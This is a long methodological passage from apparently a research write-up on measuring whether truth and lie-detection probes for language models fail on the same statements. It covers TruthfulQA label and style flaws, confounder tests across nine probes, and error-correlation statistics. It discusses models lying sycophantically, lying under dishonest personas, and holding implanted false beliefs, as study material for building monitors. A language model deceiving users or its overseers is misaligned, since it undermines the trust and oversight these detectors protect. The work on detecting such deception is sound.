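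Lin and colleagues designed the TruthfulQA questions to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. This makes the benchmark a natural place to look for statements on which truth conflicts with likelihood and common belief. But not every question isolates this conflict. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more that they expected to be difficult. They accept that some questions may be hard because of their wording rather than because of a misconception.

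A researcher should not apply this filter with the probes under test. Keeping only the statements that both probes get wrong would produce joint errors through the selection itself.

The labels are good but imperfect. One outside researcher saw a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the benchmark on 7% of them. Another answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers as false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the outside researchers' mistakes. Still, a label error rate near 6% would be enough to produce the spurious correlation in the invented example above.

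Converting the questions into statements also takes care. "No comment" counts as a truthful answer in TruthfulQA because it asserts nothing false, but a truth probe can't sensibly classify it. Other answers go out of date, such as those about which countries have longer working hours than Mexico.

#### Clues in the wording

The true and false answers also differ in style. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question, partly because many wrong options paraphrased one another, so the option unlike the rest was often correct. The benchmark's developers responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. They found that nearly all models did better on the new version, which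 suggests that the models had not been relying on the extra options.

The new version has surface clues of its own. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. They kept both answers to a question in the same part of the data, so the classifier could not benefit from having seen one of them in training. Negation was the most important clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

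Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often appropriate when a question concerns a misconception. This makes the benchmark risky for comparing probes, because two probes that both associate negation with truth would agree and be right on many of the answers, and so look more reliable than they are.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the imbalance, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. On these, the six features had an AUROC of only 0.528. They also built a set of 131 misconception questions in which the false answers have the features typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was 26.7% accurate on this set when trained on the full benchmark and 45.0% accurate when trained on the cleaned version. Cleaning evidently helped, but the classifier still did worse than guessing. A reversed set like this is a better test of shared stylistic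 errors than a cleaned one, because probes that rely on style fail visibly on it.

#### Familiar questions

TruthfulQA has also probably leaked into training data, according to a report cited in *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models. Developers may also have trained models to answer TruthfulQA questions, or similar ones, truthfully. In 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful on it, but *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest.

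Well-known misconceptions can make the results of a joint-error test too favourable. If the training text repeatedly identifies a claim as a myth, two probes may both classify it correctly and still fail together on a less famous misconception.

Several methods test whether a model is already familiar with a benchmark, but none is conclusive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applies three of them to 14 models on benchmarks including TruthfulQA. The first checks whether the model gives a fairly high probability even to the least likely tokens in a question. The second checks whether it gives a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. The third hides a wrong answer option and checks whether the model can reproduce it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that methods based on probabilities perform close to chance when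 the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike, and that the order test misses paraphrases.

A probe for familiarity is a flawed alternative because it would use any difference between the seen and unseen texts, including topic, date and style. Braun therefore requires a comparison set that nobody could distinguish from the suspect set by its text alone. His corrected method found no contamination even in models deliberately trained on test questions, so it is still unknown whether models have a direction for familiarity.

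The safest approach is to write new statements that match the public ones in topic, length and style. If two probes make many more joint errors on the new statements, the public ones were probably too familiar to be a fair test. In that case, TruthfulQA is more useful as a source of ideas for new statements than as a test set.

### What the model itself gets wrong

Two probes may both misclassify a misconception because the model has learned the popular falsehood. Or the model may normally answer correctly but contradict that answer in the test, perhaps because the prompt has it play a character. A better probe could help in the second case but probably not in the first, so the set should include a label for each statement showing which case applies.

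Researchers can find out by asking the model under a neutral prompt before running the test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question from a model told only that it was a helpful assistant. They call a consistent answer the model's default belief, and they discarded questions on which that belief was wrong. Ying and colleagues also recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions before adding a user's opinion to the prompt.

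Discarding the model's own mistakes removes some of the most important cases for testing truth probes, though it makes sense for a lie detector, which looks for statements that contradict what the model would otherwise say. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to implant false facts in a model and found that truth probes often classified these as true. They caution that the probes may have worked less well on chat-style text, because they also did this with the original model. Even so, probes that faithfully read the model's beliefs would all be wrong whenever the model is.

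It therefore seems best to keep both kinds of statement and report the joint errors for each separately. Statements on which the model's answers vary can form a third group. Models trained to give wrong answers on cue offer more control over the second case, since the researcher knows when the model is contradicting itself.

### Three confounding features in nine probes

The experiments by von Klinski and colleagues show most clearly why each confounding feature needs its own test. The researchers began with 15 characters who reject established facts. Five could exist today, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction or alternative history, and five come from the past, such as a medieval physician. Each character has about 100 yes-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. For example, one question for a Ptolemaic astronomer is whether the Earth travels around the Sun once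 a year.

Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. An automated judge checked that the assistant was right and the character clearly wrong, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that passed for all three models. After a manual review, 1,486 questions remained, with 8,916 responses (six per question).

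In the first version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. The prompt alone reveals which answers are true, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. In the second version, both answers follow the character's prompt, which removes this clue. However, the true answer is now less likely than the false one and no longer fits the role that the prompt asks the model to play.

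#### The confounder tests

To find out which features the probes relied on, von Klinski and colleagues built three further datasets, each with one feature opposed to truth.

The likelihood test has 200 examples. Each one gives the model a series of questions with mostly wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewards mistakes. By the last question, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one in every example. The wrong answer also earns a point, so the test does not fully separate likelihood from reward.

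The persona-belief test also has 200 examples. In each, the prompt assigns the model a character who privately holds a false belief. Nora, for instance, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt also allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so a false answer matches the character's belief without obeying an instruction.

The compliance test has 400 examples and concerns formatting. If the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets, the correct number appears in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones. Other prompts ask for round brackets, so the bracket shape alone does not reveal the answer.

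Von Klinski and colleagues ran these tests on eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and on a probe of their own. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data:

- Marks/Bürger Truth learned from plain statements about cities and translations, both affirmative and negated. Marks/Bürger Lie used the same statements as replies in a chat.
- Zou RepE and Goldowsky-Dill RepE learned from scientific facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest.
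- Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay learned from scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.
- Cooney DYL asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads the activations at its reply.
- Cundy DolusChat learned from nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest responses, paired so that the prompt does not give away the label.
- MacDiarmid CP compares "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". Goldowsky-Dill SD does the same with "Are you being deceptive?".

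The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete inversion.

| Probe | Characters, own prompts | Characters, shared prompt | Compliance | Persona belief | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 | 0.621 | 0.982 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 | 0.747 | 0.399 |
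| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.640 | 0.720 |
| Zou RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 | 1.000 | 0.588 |
| Cooney DYL | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| MacDiarmid CP | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 | 0.000 | 0.643 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

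Six of the nine earlier rows score between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer follows its own prompt. All six would look like good probes from this test alone, but two of them fall below chance when both answers follow the same prompt. Cooney DYL scores 0.328 when both answers follow the character's prompt and 0.991 when the same answers follow the assistant's, so the difference must come from the context.

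Compliance has the most consistent effect. Eight of the nine earlier rows score below chance, from 0.032 to 0.393. The exception, Goldowsky-Dill SD, scores 0.956 but appears to have the same problem with its sign reversed. It is inverted on other tests, scoring 0.196 on the characters' own prompts and 0.000 on persona belief. Reversing its sign would raise these scores to 0.804 and 1.000 but lower its compliance score to 0.044, in line with most of the other probes. This is a good reason to fix a probe's sign before the test.

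The pattern is very different on persona belief, where scores range from 0 to 1. Three of the earlier probes separate the answers perfectly and Cooney DYL nearly does, even though all four do very badly on compliance.

How useful a second probe is depends on the confounding feature. On compliance, Marks/Bürger Truth and Zou RepE both score about 0.07, so neither would be much use as a check on the other. On persona belief, Zou RepE scores 1.000 and Marks/Bürger Truth scores 0.621, so Zou RepE could correct many of Marks/Bürger Truth's mistakes. On likelihood, Marks/Bürger Truth scores 0.982 and Zou RepE scores 0.588, so Marks/Bürger Truth could correct many of Zou RepE's. A single error correlation for all three features would hide these differences, and its value would depend on how many statements of each kind the set contained.

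#### What the scores leave open

These AUROCs do not show which statements two probes both get wrong. Marks/Bürger Truth and Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay have similar scores on persona belief (0.621 and 0.640), but they could misclassify the same answers or different ones. As a hypothetical example, two probes that are each wrong on 40% of statements could share all of their errors or none. If each were wrong on 90%, both would be wrong on at least 80% of the statements.

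The compliance results look more like the second situation, because a probe with an AUROC near 0 ranks almost every false answer above almost every true one. But two such probes would share no errors if one had a threshold so high that it called every statement false and the other had a threshold so low that it called every statement true. Calculating an error correlation therefore requires each probe's classification of each statement.

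The results also vary between models. On compliance, Cundy DolusChat scores 0.032 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. On persona belief, Marks/Bürger Lie scores 0.791, 0.000 and 1.000 on the same three models. A measurement on one model is therefore poor evidence about the same pair of training methods on another.

The compliance score also depends on the layer. Von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the layer using held-out data from each probe's training set. For Goldowsky-Dill RepE, this rule picked layer 4, where the probe did little better than chance on most tests, so they used layer 22, which worked best on a separate role-play dataset. The compliance score is 0.520 at layer 4 and 0.170 at layer 22. Someone who chose the layer after seeing the compliance results could therefore remove the inversion without improving the probe.

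#### The new probe

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions whose prompts require the wrong answer. In those questions, the true answer violates the instruction and is also much less likely, so neither compliance nor likelihood can serve as a proxy for truth. As they note, this makes the perfect scores on the confounder tests unsurprising.

The character data are stronger evidence, since the probe did not train on them. Under the shared prompt, the probe scores 0.976 on Llama, compared with 0.885 for Marks/Bürger Lie, which was trained on similar data without the added questions. Its lowest score is 0.693 on Gemma 3, for a British wizard from the Harry Potter books. Fictional characters also gave the lowest score on the other two models. Perhaps the training text describes these fictional worlds so thoroughly that their facts get mixed up with real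 ones.

Other confounding features probably remain. On Gemma 4, Cooney DYL scores at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on the characters with a shared prompt. None of the three features, at least as these tests measure them, accounts for that failure. A set of misconceptions should therefore include some statements that don't target any feature on the list. Once a feature has guided a probe's training, a good score on that feature no longer shows how the probe will handle an unfamiliar one.

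### Variety of topic and variety of context

Transfer results from Ying and colleagues suggest that including many subjects isn't enough to cover unknown features. They trained separate probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes transferred well across these kinds. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

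Almost all of them failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Ying and colleagues paired each lie with an honest answer given to the same supposed expert on the same question, so that only the expert's preferred option and the model's reply differed. The second was what they call expectation-inverted lying, where the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. In this setting the user expects false statements, rather than true ones as in ordinary conversation.

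The five kinds of truth cover different subjects, but all come from contexts in which the user wants a correct answer. Good transfer among them is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe works when that expectation changes. The activations contained the information needed to detect these lies, since the jointly trained probe described earlier did well on them too.

Unlike the compliance scores near 0, an AUROC of 0.55 does not show whether the probes make the same errors. Probes this close to guessing could share most of their mistakes or almost none, so measuring the overlap requires their answers to individual statements.

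Further training can also change the result. Ying and colleagues compared the chat model Llama 3.3 70B with its base model. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Researchers should therefore run the misconception set on the exact version of the model whose answers they want to check, and again after any further training.

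## Computing error correlation from labelled answers

A researcher can run two probes on a set of misconceptions, mark each answer right or wrong, and count how often each of the four combinations occurs. The table shows made-up counts for 400 misconceptions.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | 350 | 50 | 400 |

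Probe A is wrong on 15% of the statements and probe B on 12.5%. If their errors were independent, B would be wrong on 12.5% of the 60 statements A gets wrong, or 7.5 joint errors. The table has 30, four times as many.

All the usual statistics for overlapping errors can be calculated from these four counts. In the formulas below, RR is the number of statements that both probes get right, WR the number that only A gets wrong, RW the number that only B gets wrong, and WW the number that both get wrong. N is the total number of statements, and e_A and e_B are the error rates of A and B.

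| Statistic | Formula | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | WW / N | 7.5% | How often are both probes wrong? |
| P(B wrong given A wrong) | WW / (WW + WR) | 50% | When A fails, how often does B fail too? |
| Disagreement rate | (WR + RW) / N | 12.5% | How often does a difference reveal that one probe is wrong? |
| Odds ratio | (RR × WW) / (WR × RW) | 16 | How much higher are the odds of B being wrong when A is wrong than when A is right? |
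| Yule's Q | (RR × WW − WR × RW) / (RR × WW + WR × RW) | 0.88 | What is the odds ratio on a scale from −1 to 1? |
| Phi | (WW/N − e_A e_B) / √(e_A(1 − e_A) e_B(1 − e_B)) | 0.48 | How strongly do the two right-or-wrong records correlate? |
| Kappa | (observed − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | 0.47 | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance occurs? |

The conditional probability of error depends on which probe's errors you condition on. B is wrong on 50% of the statements that A gets wrong, but A is wrong on 60% of those that B gets wrong. Either figure needs a baseline for comparison. For the first, the baseline is B's error rate on the statements that A gets right, which is only 5.9%.

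The odds ratio is B's odds of being wrong when A is wrong (30 to 30, or 1) divided by B's odds of being wrong when A is right (20 to 320, or 1/16), which gives 16. An odds ratio of 1 means the two probes' errors are independent, as does a value of 0 for Q, phi or kappa.

The expected agreement in kappa is the share of statements on which two independent probes with these accuracies would both be right or both be wrong. Here that is 0.85 × 0.875 + 0.15 × 0.125, or 76.25%. The observed agreement is 87.5%, so kappa is 11.25 divided by 23.75, or about 0.47. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* interprets kappa for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of statements on which one would have to copy whether the other was right or wrong, if it behaved independently on the rest. The accuracies here differ slightly, so the copying share is 44% if B copies A and 51% if A copies B.

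Someone who relies on the probes' agreement needs one more number, the chance that an agreed answer is right:

RR / (RR + WW) = 320 / 350 = 91.4%

When the two probes agree, their answer is right 91.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for B alone. A researcher who assumed that their errors were independent would expect 2.5% of the agreed answers to be wrong, but the actual figure is 8.6%.

### Why the statistics can rank pairs differently

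The next table compares this pair with two others, also made up. Each pair classifies 400 statements.

| | Error rates | Both wrong | Phi | Kappa | Q | Disagreement | Agreed answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 15%, 12.5% | 7.5% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 12.5% | 91.4% |
| Two weak probes | 30%, 30% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 40% | 83.3% |
| Weak and strong probe | 20%, 2% | 2% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 18% | 97.6% |

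The original pair is worst by phi, the two weak probes are worst by joint error rate, and the pair with one weak and one strong probe is worst by Q. All three results are correct because each statistic measures something different. The two weak probes have nearly independent errors, but they make so many that both are often wrong. The original pair has fewer joint errors, but far more than its accuracies would produce by chance.

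In the pair with one strong probe, the weak probe makes all 8 of the strong probe's errors, so Q is 1, its maximum. Requiring the two probes to agree therefore removes some of the strong probe's correct answers and none of its wrong ones. This lowers accuracy slightly, from 98% for the strong probe alone to 97.6% for the agreed answers. Phi for this pair is 0.29, which does not reveal that the weak probe catches none of the strong probe's errors.

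Published work disagrees about whether to use phi or kappa. *Beyond accuracy* uses kappa, arguing that correlation is not a suitable measure of agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses phi, arguing that kappa mixes dependence with the error rates. For comparing two probes, the choice matters less than this disagreement suggests. Phi and kappa are identical when the two error rates are equal, and otherwise kappa is somewhat closer to zero. Phi is more convenient because it can be used directly in the formula for the joint error rate, but it also depends on the error rates.

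### Limits set by the error rates

Two error rates leave only a certain range for the joint error rate. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of compressed language models, proves the equivalent result for joint correctness. For errors, it becomes

max(0, e_A + e_B − 1) ≤ joint error rate ≤ min(e_A, e_B)

The upper limit holds because the probes can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. The lower limit is above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, because some errors must then overlap.

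In the original example, the probes could make anywhere from 0 to 50 joint errors. Agreed answers would be right 100% of the time with 0 joint errors and 87.2% of the time with 50. So if we know only that the probes are 85% and 87.5% accurate, their agreement could be perfect evidence that an answer is right or no help at all.

The same limits apply to phi and kappa. If A shared all 50 of B's errors, phi would be 0.90 rather than 1, because A makes 10 errors that B doesn't. If they shared none, phi would be −0.16. Two fairly accurate probes cannot have a strongly negative phi, so −0.1 would be more than halfway from 0 to the minimum here.

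Larger gaps in accuracy lower the ceiling much further. In the pair with error rates of 20% and 2%, the phi of 0.29 and the kappa of 0.15 are the highest possible. In the extreme case, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* proves that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one classifier is perfect, regardless of how the other performs. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a general ceiling on kappa for two accuracies that differ by d:

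kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For a gap of 18 percentage points, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.65. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the accuracies lie on either side of 50%, so the true ceiling for the pair in the table is much lower. Qian and colleagues prefer to correlate the underlying scores, which avoids this dependence on accuracy but measures something different.

*Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) provides a real table to which these limits apply. It compares two instruments, an auditor and a language model acting as a judge, that decide whether replies show a certain behaviour. Both were right on 484 replies, only the auditor on 39, only the judge on 170, and neither on 27. The 27 joint errors are 1.5 times the 18 expected if the errors were independent. Phi is 0.097, and its maximum at these error rates is 0.52, so the overlap is real but modest.

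The same study reports McNemar's test, which compares the two counts of unshared errors (39 and 170) to test whether the instruments have equal error rates. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁰, but as the study notes, this has no bearing on whether the errors are independent.

### How well diversity measures predict a vote

Researchers who combine classifiers have long hoped to use such statistics to predict which combinations will work. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) tested ten of these statistics, including phi, Q, the disagreement rate and the joint error rate, which they call double fault.

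In simulations where the classifiers were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally dependent, all ten measures had rank correlations above 0.93 in absolute value with the majority vote's improvement over the best single classifier. The relationship was weaker when some pairs could be more dependent than others. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects. Across these teams, nine of the measures had correlations of about 0.5 with the accuracy of the vote. The tenth, which is higher for teams whose errors rarely coincide, had a correlation of 0.74.

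Kuncheva and Whitaker then built 14,700 real teams by dividing ten measurements of breast tissue into three subsets and training one classifier on each. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's improvement over the best classifier. The correlation was 0.21 for phi and 0.17 for Q. Unexpectedly, teams with a higher joint error rate improved slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), perhaps because less accurate teams have more room to improve. They concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" here.

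Joint errors predicted the accuracy of the vote itself better. In further experiments with nine classifiers, the joint error rate was one of the two measures that tracked this accuracy best. Shipp and Kuncheva got a similar result, which didn't surprise them because the joint error rate partly measures accuracy. Bian and Chen (2019), in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, report that diversity still has no agreed definition and that increasing it reduces error effectively only within certain ranges.

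These results are a reason not to assume that the pair of probes with the lowest phi will be the most reliable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a recent example with language models that judge which of two responses is better. Three judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56 and made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A mixed group of eleven judges had an average correlation of 0.19. But a majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the eleven, because the three were individually much more accurate.

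Someone testing truth probes can also use the labelled set to measure directly how often the probes are right when they agree, instead of predicting it from phi or Q.

### Separate tables for false positives and false negatives

A false positive is a false statement that a probe calls true, and a false negative is a true statement that it calls false. Each statement has only one correct label, so when two probes misjudge the same statement, they make the same kind of error. Combining false positives and false negatives in one table can hide complete dependence between the probes' errors.

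Suppose two probes, A and B, have identical scores on every statement but different thresholds. A's threshold is too low, so it classifies too many statements as true, and B's is too high, so it classifies too many as false. The counts below are made up.

| | False statements | True statements | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Only A wrong | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Only B wrong | 0 | 76 | 76 |
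| Both wrong | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Phi | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.15 |

Every statement that B labels true also clears A's lower threshold, so checking A adds nothing when B's label is "true", and checking B adds nothing when A's label is "false". The separate tables show this because each has an empty cell for one of the two cases in which only one probe is wrong. In the combined table, however, the probes appear to make different mistakes, since phi is negative and there are 8 joint errors, fewer than half of the 17.6 expected under independence.

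The opposite distortion can occur when both probes lean towards "true", because both then make most of their errors on false statements. In another invented example, each probe is wrong on 40% of the false statements and 2% of the true ones, with independent errors within each class. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the combined phi is 0.22, entirely because of the shared lean. Adjusting the thresholds might remove much of this dependence, but a shared confounding feature would remain.

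*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) defines error correlation separately for each true label and counts classifiers as independent only if it is zero for both. It measures this correlation as a covariance, which is smaller than phi. Two classifiers that are 60% accurate and make identical errors would have a covariance of 0.24 and a phi of 1.

With real classifiers, the overlap in errors can differ greatly between classes. The rates reported in *Exposure is not manifestation* imply that the auditor and the judge made 27 errors in common, all on replies where both missed the behaviour. Among the 495 replies without the behaviour, the auditor made 123 errors and the judge 2, with no overlap. Each was therefore a good check on the other's false alarms but not on its misses, a difference that the single phi of 0.097 for both classes together doesn't show.

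Kohli studied nine language models that labelled sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average phi was 0.48 for pairs whose correct label was "contradiction", compared with 0.39 overall. The models also overused that label, which was correct for 16.5% of the pairs but made up 51% of the wrong labels on pairs that every model got wrong.

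Separate tables also let researchers adjust for a different mix of true and false statements. In the example with two thresholds, the probes agree in labelling 60% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones as true. If half of all statements are true, a statement that both probes label as true is true 96.8% of the time. If only a tenth are true, the figure falls to 76.9% with the same probes.

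### Results for each family and confounding feature

A pooled table also averages over misconceptions that may have little in common. The 400 statements in the original example might divide as follows, by the confounding feature each was written to test.

| | Common belief | Other features | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Both right | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| Only A wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
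| Only B wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Phi | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Agreed answer right | 69.0% | 98.9% | 91.4% |

The pooled figure of 91.4% describes neither group. Agreement between probes is good evidence about the 300 statements but poor evidence about statements where common belief conflicts with truth.

Part of a pooled correlation arises because one group is harder than another. If the probes' errors were independent within each group, we would expect 11.2 joint errors on common belief and 1.5 on the rest, for a total of 12.7. Assuming independence across the pooled answers gives only 7.5. The difference in difficulty therefore explains about 5 of the 22.5 excess joint errors, and the other 17 or so come from overlap within the groups.

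Kohli made a similar comparison by sorting items by how much human annotators disagreed about them. Randomly shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average phi from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explained only a small part of the correlation, though a finer measure might explain more.

Each family also needs its own line, because the 27 joint errors on common belief could come from 27 different myths or from only six, with four or five versions each. A family is usually too small for a meaningful phi, but a researcher can still list its joint errors, report how many families have at least one, and recalculate the pooled results giving every family equal weight. If the results change a lot, a few large families were responsible for the original results.

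### Three or more probes

Three probes form three pairs, and checking each pair is not enough. For three made-up sets of probes, the table gives the number of statements out of 1,000 on which none, one, two or all three probes are wrong. In every set, each probe is wrong 10% of the time and each pair makes exactly the 10 joint errors expected if their errors are independent, so every phi is 0.

| | Fully independent | Errors coincide in threes | Errors coincide only in twos |
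|---|---|---|---|
| None wrong | 729 | 720 | 730 |
| One wrong | 243 | 270 | 240 |
| Two wrong | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Unanimous answer wrong | 0.14% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Majority vote wrong | 2.8% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

When errors coincide in threes, all three probes fail together on 1% of statements instead of 0.1%. A unanimous answer is then ten times as likely to be wrong as under full independence, but the three two-by-two tables don't show this. This would happen if a few statements misled every probe while the remaining errors were spread out evenly enough to cancel the effect on each pair. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but even when pairs are correlated, the pairwise figures don't determine how often all the probes fail together.

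The set that is worst for unanimous answers is best for a majority vote, so whether a pattern of errors is harmful depends on how someone plans to combine the answers.

For this reason *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines error correlations among any number of classifiers. For three classifiers, one scores each classifier on each statement (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), subtracts that classifier's error rate, multiplies the three results for each statement and averages the products over all statements. This gives 0 for the fully independent set above and 0.009 for the set whose errors coincide in threes. The number is hard to interpret on its own, and a count of the statements that all the probes get wrong conveys the risk better.

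Averaging phi over the pairs loses still more information. Kuncheva and Whitaker list a team of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects and have an average phi of −0.06. The team's majority vote is right on only 17 objects, even though the negative average suggests that the classifiers' errors offset each other and that voting should help. The average hides a phi of 0.44 between two of the classifiers, which outvote the third on 8 objects that only the third gets right.

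Hossain and colleagues produced a larger version of this problem. They used ten judges, some strongly biased towards responses in a particular position, and reversed the correct labels for examples where those judges strongly supported the other response. With 20% of the labels reversed, only 79% of the decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right. Yet the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would normally suggest a more independent group.

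The same weakness affects a popular summary, the effective number of independent votes among k classifiers:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

Kohli's nine models had an average phi of 0.391, for which the formula gives about 2.2 independent votes. But it gives the same value, 3, for all three sets in the table above, including the one where errors coincide in threes. Hossain and colleagues caution that this value describes how much information the group provides about an average error rate and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

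Kohli found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Three labels were possible, so the models could give different wrong answers, and they agreed on only 29 of the 51 items they all got wrong. With only two possible answers, as with truth probes, they would have agreed on all 51, and their unanimous answers would have been right 85% of the time.

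### What to report

The most important results to report are the four counts, in separate tables for true and false statements within each confounding feature, plus a pooled table. Readers can then calculate the other statistics or reweight the counts for a different mix of statements. For three or more probes, the equivalent is a count of statements for each pattern of right and wrong answers, so three probes have eight counts.

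Next to each table, the report should give both probes' error rates, the observed and expected joint errors, and the share of agreed answers that are correct. It should also give the conditional probabilities in both directions, because a strong probe may be a useful check on a weak one even if the reverse isn't true. Each estimate needs a confidence interval that treats statements from the same family as related.

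Phi is a reasonable one-number summary if it is reported with its highest possible value. Kuncheva and Whitaker recommend Q instead because it is easy to calculate and equals 0 under independence. Q seems the wrong choice for truth probes because it reaches 1 whenever either probe makes no errors that the other avoids, which can happen by chance when there are few errors. The odds ratio has the same problem more obviously, since it becomes infinite.

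Finally, researchers should publish every probe's answer to every statement, as Goel and colleagues urge for language models in general. Published tables cover only the pairs and groups their creators thought to compare. With the individual answers, someone who builds a new probe can test it against the old ones on the same misconceptions.

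## Deciding how many labelled errors are needed

Accurate probes need a large test set, because the information about shared failures comes from their errors.

Suppose that two probes are each wrong on 5% of statements. If their errors are independent, the joint error rate (how often both are wrong) is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one statement in 400. In a test of 400 statements, each probe would make about 20 errors, and with independent errors they would share about one. Even if the test finds exactly one shared error, the exact 95% confidence interval for the joint error rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.4%. A rate of 1.4% would mean an error correlation (phi) of about 0.24, so the test can't distinguish independent errors from moderately correlated ones.

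### When no joint errors appear

If the true joint error rate is p, the chance that n independent statements contain no joint errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30.

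By this rule, 400 statements without a joint error are compatible with a joint error rate of up to 0.75%, three times what independence predicts. Lowering the bound to 0.25% takes 1,200 statements without a joint error. However, two probes with independent errors would make an average of three joint errors in 1,200 statements, so requiring none would reject about 95% of such pairs.

The limit therefore has to be higher than the rate expected if the probes' errors were independent. A limit of 1% might be acceptable for these probes, because at that rate 1.1% of their agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 0.3% under independence and 5% for either probe alone. The table shows several tests that would each put the 95% upper bound at 1%.

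| Joint errors allowed | Statements needed | Chance that independent probes pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 87% |

The smallest test requires little labelling, but it fails more than half of the pairs with independent errors. The researcher should choose a row before the test, because adding statements until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

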